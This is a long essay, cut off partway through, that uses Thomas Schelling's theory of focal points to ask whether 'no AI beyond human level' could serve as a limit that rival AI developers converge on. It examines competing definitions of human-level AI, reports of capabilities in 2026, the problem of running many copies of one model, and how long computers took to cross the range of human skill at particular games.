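# Human-level capability as a Schelling point for limiting AI

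## What makes a limit a Schelling point?

A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people pick when their choices need to match, because each expects the others to find it obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), an article that became the central chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), his book about adversaries who also have interests in common. He wrote the article less than four years after the Korean armistice, and his main example was limited war. Two powers at war may both want to restrain the fighting, which requires a limit that both will observe. They often have to find that limit without negotiating, since neither wants to look eager and neither would trust the other's promise.

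Companies and states competing over AI may each prefer that everyone stop at some level of capability, but not want to stop alone. One candidate limit is "no AI beyond human level", where human level means matching people's performance at cognitive work, though this leaves open which people and which work. Whether rivals could converge on that limit and keep to it depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what makes limits between rivals hold in general.

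### The matching game

Schelling begins with a man who loses his wife in a department store, with no plan for where to meet. He can't rely on guessing where she would go by herself, because she will go where she expects him to go, and he will go where he thinks she expects him. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it. Game theorists call something common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

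In the simplest case, two players who cannot communicate see the same n options, and both win a prize if they name the same one. If nothing distinguishes the options, the players can only pick at random, so they match with probability 1/n, which is 10 per cent with ten options and 1 per cent with a hundred. If one option stands out, so that each player picks it with probability p, they match on it with probability p × p, regardless of the number of options. That is 81 per cent if p is 0.9 and 98 per cent if p is 0.99.

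Schelling tried such puzzles on a sample he admitted was unscientific. Of 42 people who had to name heads or tails, 36 said heads, so two of them picked at random would match about three times in four. When he showed 41 people a grid of sixteen squares, 24 ticked the top left corner, so two of them would match more than a third of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if they had ticked at random. Most of those told to meet a stranger somewhere in New York chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling thought they might have chosen the station because they came from New Haven, Connecticut. Researchers have since replicated results of this kind many times, according to a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

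People who succeed at this do more than say the first thing that comes to mind. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an experiment in which people named a year or an English city. Many who answered freely gave their birth year or home town. When matching answers earned money, most gave 1990, then the current year, and London.

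Schelling thought that a focal point needs both prominence and some kind of uniqueness. A store's "lost and found" counter is a good meeting place unless there are several. In one of his trials, people had to choose a meeting place on a map with a single house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones. With three equally good houses, two people who each chose a house would have had only a one in three chance of meeting, and people who see this may decide not to choose a house.

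A recent experiment suggests that a focal point works better when it is the only option that stands out. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered students in San Diego five dollars for matching an anonymous partner's choice from three names. When the names were two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When they were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38 per cent chose the city, and pairs matched no more often than they would have by chance. With Lincoln, Washington and the less famous Tianjin, the share choosing the city fell to 22 per cent. Students could still tell that the city was the odd one out, since at least 80 per cent picked it in every version of a separate task that paid them for agreeing on the odd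 one out.

So an option can differ in kind from all the others and people may still fail to converge on it. Practice helped much only when the options stayed the same. In a further test, groups that chose among the same three names for seven rounds, and saw everybody's choices after each, raised their median matching rate from 37 per cent to 85 per cent, mostly by converging on whichever name had led early on. Groups that faced a new set of names each round hardly improved. The participants were students playing for small sums, and statesmen may think harder, but statesmen dealing with a new weapon or technology get little practice.

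### Why bargains settle at a break

The couple in the store want the same thing, but a conspicuous option can also coordinate people whose interests conflict. Schelling changed the heads-or-tails game so that two heads paid player A three dollars and player B two, two tails paid the reverse, and a mismatch paid nothing. Most players still chose heads, including 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's. Those B's accepted the smaller payoff because tails would pay them nothing unless the A's chose it too. Schelling called this tacit bargaining, in which players reach a shared outcome through actions and expectations, without a negotiated text.

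In another of these games, which is closer to war, two commanders who cannot confer must each order troops to occupy a line on a map. If the lines overlap, the armies fight, and if they leave a gap, the position is unstable and a clash follows. The map shows roads, houses and one river. Well over half the players on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The others chose such different lines that only one of the 56 possible pairings among them matched. A road might have served as well in principle, but the map had several, so "the road" did not identify a single line.

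Schelling also used the river to explain ordinary haggling. In most bargains, there is a range of deals that both sides would prefer to no deal. At any point in that range, at least one side would concede more if it had to, and the other side may well know this. Schelling argued that the concessions still stop at a point where neither side expects the other to retreat further, and that such points tend to differ in kind from those around them. The reason for stopping there may be weak, but a negotiator can at least defend it by asking, "If not here, where?"

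Schelling gave the example of a bargainer who has been demanding 60 per cent. If the bargainer comes down to 50, the other side can believe that the concessions are over. But if the bargainer comes down to 49, only one point lower, the other side will expect further concessions. Similarly, when an army retreats to a river, its enemy expects it to make a stand there. The enemy can also push the army back to the river without seeming to want unlimited retreat. If the army retreats any further, neither side knows where to expect a stand.

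### Limits in war

Schelling concluded from this that limits adversaries reach tacitly, or through partial and haphazard negotiation, must be "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives" and not just different in degree.

Schelling's best-known example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. There had been earlier agreements, but Schelling thought the restraint was largely tacit, and he asked what other rule the two sides could have reached without negotiating. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been more impartial in their effect on the war. But a complete ban is easier to reach tacitly because it leaves no questions about how much gas is allowed, where, or in what circumstances. Under a partial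 ban, an enemy who can only guess at the answers will probably guess wrong, and if the first attempt at a shared rule fails, there may be no second.

The Korean War had several limits of this kind. Water surrounded the peninsula, and a river marked most of its northern frontier. The thirty-eighth parallel, the old dividing line between North and South, became a strong focal point for a stalemate. The main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist", where an army could stop without signalling that it meant to go on. The belligerents also kept to a distinction between atomic bombs and all other weapons. Schelling doubted that they could have kept to a maximum bomb size or an approved list of targets. He saw the same pattern in Indochina, where the United States gave the French equipment but no troops. Washington could have added air support and shown that it would go no further, but if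 it had sent a few ground troops, no one would have believed that it would keep to that number.

None of these lines had to correspond to a physical or legal barrier. Schelling observed that the land a hundred miles north of the border between Iran and the Soviet Union was much like the land a hundred miles south of it. The border mattered because there was no other plausible place to stop. If the Soviet Union let a small incursion pass, it would be conceding that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war. Such lines therefore help defend against salami tactics, in which one side crosses a limit by steps each too small to provoke a response. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that a state may react fiercely to a trivial violation to protect its reputation, because a mild response could lead everyone to expect it to surrender much more. This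 keeps the peace only if neighbours agree on where the border runs, since otherwise what one side regards as defence is aggression to the other.

Schelling discussed nuclear weapons in an appendix to the book. By the late 1950s engineers had made warheads small enough for local use by ground troops, and some strategists argued that these were simply another form of artillery. Schelling largely agreed with them about the physics. Nuclear weapons came in a nearly continuous range of sizes and uses, so he thought no limit within that range would hold. People could draw a line anywhere, and nobody had grounds to expect it in one place rather than another. The distinction between nuclear and other weapons rested on a tradition of treating them as different, which both sides knew about.

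Schelling illustrated this with a thought experiment. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, and they win a prize if they all write the same thing. They may set limits by size, by target, by who may use the weapons, or by whether there is a warning. They may also write "no limits" or "no nuclear weapons at all". Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would find that others had done the same, while those who wrote anything more elaborate would match few others or none. He reported no data, and he said the exercise would not prove which limits could hold in a war. The later record of nuclear non-use fits his argument, though it has other possible explanations. The exercise does give "different in kind" a testable meaning, and someone could run it on limits for AI.

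The nuclear limit rested on expectations, so people could strengthen or weaken it. Schelling thought that even prolonged talks about a test ban would strengthen it, and that using nuclear explosives for earth-moving would erode it. A single use in war might end it, since nobody could expect the same restraint in the next war.

### When the parties can talk

Governments and companies can talk to each other directly. In explicit bargaining, where the parties can exchange offers and make binding agreements, they may seem not to need to guess what the other finds obvious.

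Schelling pointed out that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something crude, such as equal shares or the terms of some earlier and barely relevant deal. The governments that funded UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, considered many formulas for their contributions and settled on a flat 1 per cent of national product. He also argued that talks with a deadline must end in a tacit game, a last moment at which each side makes its final move without hearing the other's. If both sides can foresee the outcome of that game, neither has reason to accept anything worse beforehand.

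*Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) tested this experimentally. Pairs of players had 90 seconds to divide a set of discs worth different sums of money. They made and withdrew claims on a shared screen, and if both still claimed the same disc at the end, both got nothing. Some discs lay nearer to one player's base, which made no difference under the rules but suggested who should have what. Players mostly ignored this cue and settled on the most equal division that left no money unclaimed. When two divisions were equally good by that standard and differed only in who got the larger share, players often followed the layout. In one such game, the players it favoured earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches.

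When people can talk, a conspicuous line can help them choose between equally tolerable deals, but it won't make a bad deal acceptable. This is a weaker effect than Schelling hoped for, but it seems roughly accurate for negotiated limits.

Unequal stakes can spoil a focal point even when the players don't talk. The 2020 review by Isoni and colleagues describes an experiment in which people had to match on the letter X or Y. With equal prizes, 76 per cent chose X, giving a 64 per cent chance of a match. When a match paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, with the letter determining who got more, the chance fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. In other experiments, where players divide objects laid out on a table, hints remain largely effective despite such conflicts, so the way the problem is presented evidently matters a good deal.

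Talking also lets negotiators obscure an obvious outcome they dislike. In a footnote, Schelling advised such a negotiator to find several definitions for every term and add enough "noise" to drown out the signal. He had seen this work in a game about sharing a tax bill. When the players knew only each other's incomes, most split the tax in proportion to income. When he added details of family size and spending habits, most fell back on equal shares. A negotiator could obscure a limit in the same way if its key term has many respectable definitions.

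### Choosing a limit and keeping it

The discussion so far has covered how both sides reach the same limit, but not whether they will stay there. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly all cooperation between states involves both problems. States must agree on terms before they can begin to enforce them, and each problem affects the other.

The table shows where focal points help. It uses Myerson's payoffs but replaces his labels "friendly" and "aggressive" with "keeps" and "crosses". The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one side's payoffs.

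| This side | The other side | Payoff in a stag hunt | Payoff in a prisoners' dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the limit | keeps it | 50 | 30 |
| crosses | keeps it | 40 | 50 |
| keeps the limit | crosses | 0 | 0 |
| crosses | crosses | 20 | 20 |

In the stag hunt, a side that expects the other to respect the limit does best to respect it too (50 against 40), and a side that expects the other to cross it does best to cross it too (20 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual crossing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes from which neither side gains by departing alone. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but they can get stuck in mutual crossing if each expects the other to cross. A limit that everyone finds obvious can prevent this by leading each side to expect restraint from the other.

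In the prisoners' dilemma, each side does better by crossing the limit, whatever the other does. It gets 50 rather than 30 if the other side holds back, and 20 rather than 0 if the other side crosses. The only stable outcome is that both cross and get 20, although both would get 30 if they held back. Making the limit clearer doesn't help, because each side still does better by crossing it.

Restraint can still survive if the rivals expect to face each other again. Suppose they play the prisoners' dilemma once and then the stag hunt, and both understand that any breach in the first game will lead both to cross the limit in the second. A cheater gains 20 now (50 instead of 30) but loses 30 later (20 instead of 50). Keeping the limit is therefore the better choice for anyone who values the later payoff at more than two-thirds of a present one. The arrangement depends on clear terms and a second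 game that the cheater has reason to fear. Myerson notes that a state that has made vague threats or promises will be tempted to deny that they apply when acting on them would require a sacrifice.

### Five tests

Schelling never drew up a checklist, but his argument and the later experiments suggest five tests for a proposed limit.

1. Different in kind: the limit falls at a break, so that what lies beyond it differs from what lies before it in more than amount. The break may be a matter of convention. A parallel of latitude corresponds to nothing on the ground, and yet armies have stopped at one.
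2. Unique: no other limit has an equally good claim to be the obvious one. Rivals who face three respectable lines are back among the three houses.
3. Recognised by both sides: each draws the line in the same place and knows that the other does. Using the same words for it is not enough if the two sides define them differently.
4. Visible when crossed: a breach is an event that the other side can detect and that the culprit cannot pass off as something else.
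5. Acceptable to both: each side prefers mutual restraint to having no limit, and expects a breach to cost it more than it gains. The limit need not be fair, and Schelling expected that many would not be, but a side that does better without it has no reason to stop there.

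## What would "no AI beyond human level" forbid, and who proposes it?

People who want to stop AI somewhere near human level have at least three limits in mind. Some would keep AI below that level, and some would build up to it and then stop. Others would allow AI that matches people and forbid only superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. These limits would halt development at different times, perhaps years apart, so two rivals could both endorse "no AI beyond human level" and still agree on very little.

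### Three limits under one phrase

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should close "the Gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with the breadth of human ability, and above all to superintelligence. By "full" AGI he means a system that could perform essentially all human cognitive tasks, without supervision, at least as well as top experts do. He notes that no human can do this, and that only a large group of leading experts could do it between them. Below full AGI he places "expert-competitive" systems, which match experts at most tasks but have limited autonomy, and "human-competitive" systems, which perform at about the average human level. He would regulate both kinds but not ban them. In March 2025 he already counted OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as human-competitive.

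Aguirre would therefore keep AI below human level if that means the best experts combined, but he would let it match an ordinary professional. He also worries less about ability alone than about ability combined with generality and autonomy, so he would allow a program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else.

For the superintelligence gate, he wants an international agreement with hard limits on computing power, but for the AGI gate he relies more on legal liability and licensing, because "by no extant definition will everyone agree if or when it exists". That weakens the case for the limit as a Schelling point, since rivals have to draw the line in the same place.

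Other people would let AI reach human level before stopping. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) reports that they expect AI not to be catastrophically dangerous until after that point, and that they expect human-level AI to help with safety research. Dickens takes "human level" to mean that an AI can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. He would rather pause as soon as possible, partly because human-level AI would be too profitable for developers to stop improving it. But he adds in a footnote that the two policies may have become the same by the time governments are ready to act.

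*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, proposed an engineering version of this limit. Conjecture wanted to build systems from parts that people understand. These systems would reason roughly as people do and so stay within "a human-like regime". They would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture's practical test was whether the systems could replace the humans in any scheme without drastically changing how the scheme works. The company argued that laws and institutions are implicitly designed for actors with human abilities, and that people have long experience of keeping such actors in check.

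Conjecture meant to stay at human level only temporarily, and hoped to use the bounded systems to speed up research on making superintelligence safe. It kept most technical details private, so outsiders could not judge whether the bound would hold. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* raises the worry that a working system would be "just another horse entering the race", because rivals would copy the capability, perhaps without the caution. In Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, the idea has become a way of building AI workflows that business users can read and edit.

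The ban on superintelligence alone is by far the most popular of the three limits. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. An accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The word has become harder to use since September 2026, when the US administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from both left and right.

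The Statement neither endorses nor forbids human-level AI, so the signatories did not have to agree about it. Someone trying to build it could sign, and so could someone who wants development to stop today. That probably helped the Statement attract such a broad group. But the Statement would still allow a system that outperformed 90 per cent of skilled professionals at everything.

Unlike these proposals, *AI coöperation is more possible than you think* (423175, 2022), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, started from Schelling. It argued from his account of nuclear restraint that AI needs a bright line, a property as simple to ask about as whether a weapon is nuclear. The author did not claim to know what that line should be ("I don't have the answer here") and did not suggest human level. The only candidate in the post was size, which an outsider can ask about without understanding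 the model. The post invited readers to propose other Schelling points, but nobody commented.

### Which humans, and which tasks?

Aguirre himself denies that there is any such thing as human level. People differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of cognitive work. A system may also match people at some kinds of work while being far ahead or far behind at others, a profile researchers call jagged. A limit set at human level needs a definition that deals with both problems.

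*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper from Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system gets a rating if it reaches that standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may be much better at some of them. As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its competitors "emerging", the level below "competent".

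The word "skilled" matters because most adults cannot program at all, so a system that wrote a few lines of working code would beat the median adult while remaining far behind the median programmer. The choice of level matters just as much. Morris and colleagues thought that "competent" (the 50th percentile) fitted many existing notions of AGI, but they matched OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to "exceptional" (the 99th percentile).

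Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must master, although they expected the share to be very high. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the ladder treats a system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. Morris and colleagues also did not settle whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. They suggested that this might depend on the task, since the useful comparison for a self-driving car is with a driver who has modern safety aids. If the same is true of office work, human level will rise whenever AI improves, and AI may never exceed it.

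*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one reference person and a fixed list of abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of mental testing. The list has ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 per cent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. GPT-5's results were very uneven. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, four points out of ten for visual processing, and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

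Reynolds (2025) criticizes the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. He doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. He also notes that developers work around this with very long inputs or external search, which imitate lasting memory. Whether these workarounds count again depends on which tools are allowed, since people also use notebooks to supplement their memory.

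A bigger problem is that a definition of this kind can be very permissive when used as a limit. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know when AI has all the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, so a system passes only if it has no gaps. A system with full marks in nine domains and no lasting memory would score 90 per cent, and its developer could keep improving its mathematics indefinitely without raising the score. The system could be superhuman at most things and still count as below human level. The ladder in *Levels of AGI* has a milder form of the same problem, because it does not measure how far a system exceeds people on the tasks it has mastered.

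Even if rivals agreed on the people and the tasks, the test conditions could change the result. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent with the testers' standard software, and the same model scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

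The cost of running a system raises a similar difficulty. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² arithmetic operations per puzzle on an earlier ARC test, while a competent person needs perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. An economist might not call a system human-level if it matches people only at great expense, but a negotiator trying to cap capability probably should, because the expense tends to fall.

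### The dispute over whether AI is already there

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that the language models of the time had reached human level (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). According to Johnson, who described the argument for the university, they distinguish three tiers of evidence. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation. The next is performing like an expert, with olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is making revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that critics who wanted more were confusing general intelligence with superintelligence. They also argued that it is unfair to require a machine to know everything or avoid all mistakes, since no individual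 person does.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the *Nature* article had changed the meaning of "AGI". They said the term originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that high test scores are weak evidence of that, especially when developers train their systems on similar questions. They also argued that AI's mathematical successes, which were then mostly solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems, came from recombining known techniques. Events later in the year made their argument about mathematics out of date, but not their point about reliability.

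Much of this disagreement is about which standard to use, not what the systems can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that whether a system counts as AGI depends on which family of definitions is used. The systems of 2025, for instance, fail the well-educated adult standard because it requires them to match such an adult across the whole range of abilities. The evidence is also limited. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers say that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

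The argument resumed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society notes that neither of them gave a definition or a test. The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) ("GPT-6 is far more capable, but the industry has no consensus on AGI") lists four incompatible standards now in use: economic value at OpenAI, cognitive profile at Google DeepMind, acceleration of research at Anthropic, and efficiency of learning for the researcher François Chollet. Huxiu concludes that AGI cannot have arrived, because its arrival would have ended the dispute. That doesn't follow, since people who never agreed where a threshold was can keep disagreeing after it has been passed.

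The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how that happens in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Sceptics name a feat that would change their minds, such as solving one of the great open problems in mathematics. When AI achieves it, they say nobody ever doubted it could, and name another.

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is a small precedent for using AGI as a trigger. Aguirre cites leaked documents that reportedly defined AGI in the contract as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion, which at least made the trigger measurable. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term.

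### One system under four readings

Mathematical results from autumn 2026 illustrate the problem. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. On the same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

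The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody has yet produced one that a mathematician could read through.

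People still contributed substantially. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays an account of Alpöge repeatedly giving Claude expert advice over months. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But the need for guidance varies. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, and Torres notes that most of them came from a single prompt.

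Four days after the Riemann proof, Google DeepMind and Google researchers published a test of things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers.

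AI systems show other weaknesses in longer practical jobs. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved staff leave, and lost $62,000 in four months. The same article reports that Astra could invent notation to cope with an unfamiliar environment, but discarded it afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks.

No single model produced all of these results, so the table scores a composite of the best systems of late 2026.

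| Reading of "human level" | Main evidence | Is the line behind us? |
|---|---|---|
| No better than people at any cognitive task | Programs surpassed every human at chess and Go years ago; no human had proved the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, long ago |
| As good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Expert results in mathematics and science; on ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human | Probably |
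| As good as a well-educated adult in all ten domains | Mistakes on easy visual questions; little sign of lasting memory | No |
| Better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Ahead in parts of mathematics; behind in simple visual tasks and running a shop | No |

The top row is the literal meaning of the phrase, and nobody in this debate proposes it, since it would ban chess programs. The row about the median skilled adult is closest to what Dickens means by human level. The answer for that row is the least certain, because nobody has fixed a list of tasks, and a list of long practical jobs would give a different answer from a list of exam questions. The bottom row is the limit in the Statement on Superintelligence. Aguirre's "full" AGI is a little easier to reach, but the evidence in the table suggests that AI hasn't reached it either.

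The mathematics does not settle the matter under any of the four readings. A system can help achieve what the whole profession had failed to do for 167 years and still miscount coffee mugs. Someone who cares mainly about dangerous abilities will look at what the system does best, while someone who cares about whether AI can replace a person will look at what it still does badly. If two governments signed a pledge of "no AI beyond human level" today, one could sincerely conclude that it had to withdraw its best models, and the other that it could keep training bigger ones.

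### Why a cap on each copy doesn't cap the group

All four readings compare people with a single AI system, but a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its hardware allows. Aguirre adds that an AI worker would not tire, would run faster on more computing power, and could communicate with other copies at machine speed. Engineers can also merge what different networks have learned, which passes on whole sets of skills at once, while a human expert takes decades to train.

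Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model that is exactly as able as a good engineer but works ten times as fast. If a project divides perfectly among them, they finish in a year what would take one engineer 10,000 years. Real projects do not divide so well. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, the copies can share only the other nine-tenths, and together they need 0.1 + 0.9/1,000, or about 0.101, of the time one copy would need. They are about ten times as fast as one copy, which is itself ten times as fast as a person, so they are about 99 times as fast as one engineer. A thousand human engineers with the same bottleneck would be about ten times as fast as one.

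A cap on each copy would still have some effect, because some problems depend on an idea that no member of the group can have, and adding more members of the same ability may not help. The cap would do very little to limit work that consists of many separate attempts or of long but ordinary labour, as much research and engineering does.

The definitions treat groups differently or don't address them. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the "superhuman aggregate" of what all well-educated people know and can do. By their standard, a data centre running a million copies of an AI as capable as one well-educated person is at human level. The Statement's phrase "outperform all humans" could mean each human separately or humanity working together, and the two readings would set very different limits. Aguirre more clearly defines a superintelligence as surpassing collective human expertise,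 whether through the speed or the quality of its work.

Copies also undermine the main reason for thinking human level a safe place to stop, which is Conjecture's argument that laws and institutions can cope with actors of human ability. They cope partly because such actors are scarce, slow and expensive. Conjecture's swapping test works when one system replaces one person, but it is little help in judging an office where ten thousand systems replace ten people. Dickens makes the related point that labour that is cheaper and faster than people, and that anyone can copy at will, might change society so much that earlier plans would no longer work.

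A negotiator could try to fix the limit by also capping the number of copies. People who want to stop at human level might resist this because their plan depends on the copies. A hundred thousand more researchers of ordinary ability might change the prospects for AI safety, but one more hardly would. The same workforce could also make AI more capable, and Dickens expects it to be better at this than at safety research because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

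Counting copies is hard. Aguirre would instead limit how fast any connected AI system may compute, with an initial cap of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations a second. He estimates that a model like the original GPT-4 needs roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to process text as fast as a person does, so one system at the cap could run between 10,000 and 100,000 copies at human speed. Models that reason at length before they answer need far more. Aguirre estimates that o3 needed about 10²⁰ operations a second to keep up with people on the ARC puzzles, so a system at the cap could run only one copy of it at that speed.

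## Is there a natural break in capability near human level?

If AI progress stalled, jumped or changed character at about human level, rivals would have a natural point to converge on, like a river across a battlefield, which is there whether or not the two armies have agreed to stop at it. Their different definitions of human level would then matter less. The break might be in capability itself, or capability might rise smoothly while its effects on the world change abruptly.

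### The human range on a longer scale

The best-known argument against a natural break near human level comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people picture intelligence as a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The two look far apart because we mostly compare people with each other. Their brains have the same parts arranged in much the same way, and on a scale that also included mice, chimpanzees and every possible machine, they would be at almost the same point. An AI moving up that scale would look stupid for a long time and then quickly pass everyone.

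Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human intelligence is limited by the biology of the brain. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on the energy a body can supply. Its neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors at the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. A computer that matched a brain would not be close to any of these limits. Bostrom expected that AI would probably not slow down when it reached human level, and compared it to a train passing through "Humanville Station".

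AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, tested part of this argument by estimating how long computers took to cross the range of human performance on particular tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 50 years |
| English draughts | beginner (about 1956) to level with the world champion (1994) | about 38 years |
| Go | beginner (before 1987) to superhuman (2017) | more than 30 years |
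| StarCraft, a video game | beginner (1998) to high professional (2018) | about 20 years |
| ImageNet, a test of image recognition | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and warns of discrepancies there. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) labels the 2018 level "superhuman", while the project's own summary calls it "high professional".

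AI took decades to cross the human range in every case except image recognition, so the range at a single task is wider than Yudkowsky's picture suggests. Developers put far less money and computing power into these games than they now put into AI, which may explain some of the delay. A slow crossing gives people longer to see a limit coming, but it doesn't help them choose where to stop, because "human level" is then a broad zone that runs from beginners to champions.

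Draughts has a natural stopping place, perfect play, but computers reached it thirteen years after they drew level with the world champion. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without ever having won a match against him. In 2007 Chinook's developers worked out a way of playing that guarantees at least a draw from the opening position.

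The Go program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in all three games of a match in May 2017. Three games are too few to show which player is stronger, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, also uses the results of a version released that October, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Standard rating systems assume that odds multiply. If the May version had odds of only 11 to 89 against Ke Jie, the October version would have had odds of (89/11) × (11/89), or even. So AlphaGo was the better player by October if the May version would have won more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, which seems a safe assumption given that it won all three.

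In both games, nothing in the technology marked the point where the program passed the best human. The programs did not become harder to improve, more expensive or different in design at that point. A car can likewise pass the speed of the fastest sprinter without any change in how its engine works. People knew that the programs had passed the best humans because someone had arranged a match, and even then the answer was not immediately clear.

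### The curves of 2026

The most widely used measure of general-purpose AI capability is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI system's time horizon is how long a task can take a skilled human before the system's success rate falls to 50%. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models.

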